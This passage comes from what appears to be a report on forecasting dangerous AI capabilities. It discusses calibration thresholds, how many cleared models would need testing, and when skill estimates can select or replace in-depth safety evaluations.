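If false reassurance is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, so a team would need to be more than 99% sure that a model lacks the capability before dropping the precautions. Few of the methods in the earlier sections were tested against a requirement like this. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, and an average error of six points in a benchmark score is excellent for comparing models, but neither shows whether capabilities given a 1% chance turn out to be present 1% of the time or 5%.

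Checking such a forecast takes many cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the models a method clears are dangerous, an evaluator would have to fully test about 300 cleared models and find none dangerous. The 300 models would also need to be reasonably independent, but most models are related to a few others.

### Choosing tests and replacing them

There is a good case for using skill estimates to choose which tests to run. Expert time and laboratory trials are expensive, and a model with strong chemistry and weak coding should get different tests from one with the opposite profile. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that arranges its biology evaluations this way. Preliminary evaluations use open benchmarks such as WMDP. In-depth ones compare models with experts, and the most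 ambitious would have people do realistic but safe laboratory work with and without a model's help.

However, if a team skips the in-depth tests whenever a model's preliminary score is low, it relies on the estimate alone for those models and could miss a dangerous capability. The team can limit this risk by running the in-depth tests on a random sample of cleared models, which would catch some mistakes and, over time, show how often the estimates are wrong. It could also run the in-depth tests after every large change in training, since K3's successor was much better at hacking than K3.

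The case for replacing tests is strongest where testing is impossible or pointless. Nobody will have a model help build a weapon to see whether it can, so any judgment about that task must be inferred from other evidence. Stating the skills and the rule for combining them at least lets others challenge the reasoning. Testers probably don't need to run a small model in a simulated network for 20 hours if it fails even the easy parts of a cyber test and resembles many models that failed the whole test. Developers may also want rough estimates for the dozens of intermediate versions they produce while training a model, and could keep the full tests for versions they might release.

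Between these extremes, where a safe test exists and a model might plausibly pass it, the argument for running it is much stronger. The best forecasts of withheld results relied on results from many other models on the same tasks, and few such results exist for dangerous tasks. For the four skills at 90%, further harmless tests of each skill might raise each figure to 95%, but the chance of having all four could still be anywhere from 80% to 95%. A single safe exercise that needs all four skills would test the combination directly.
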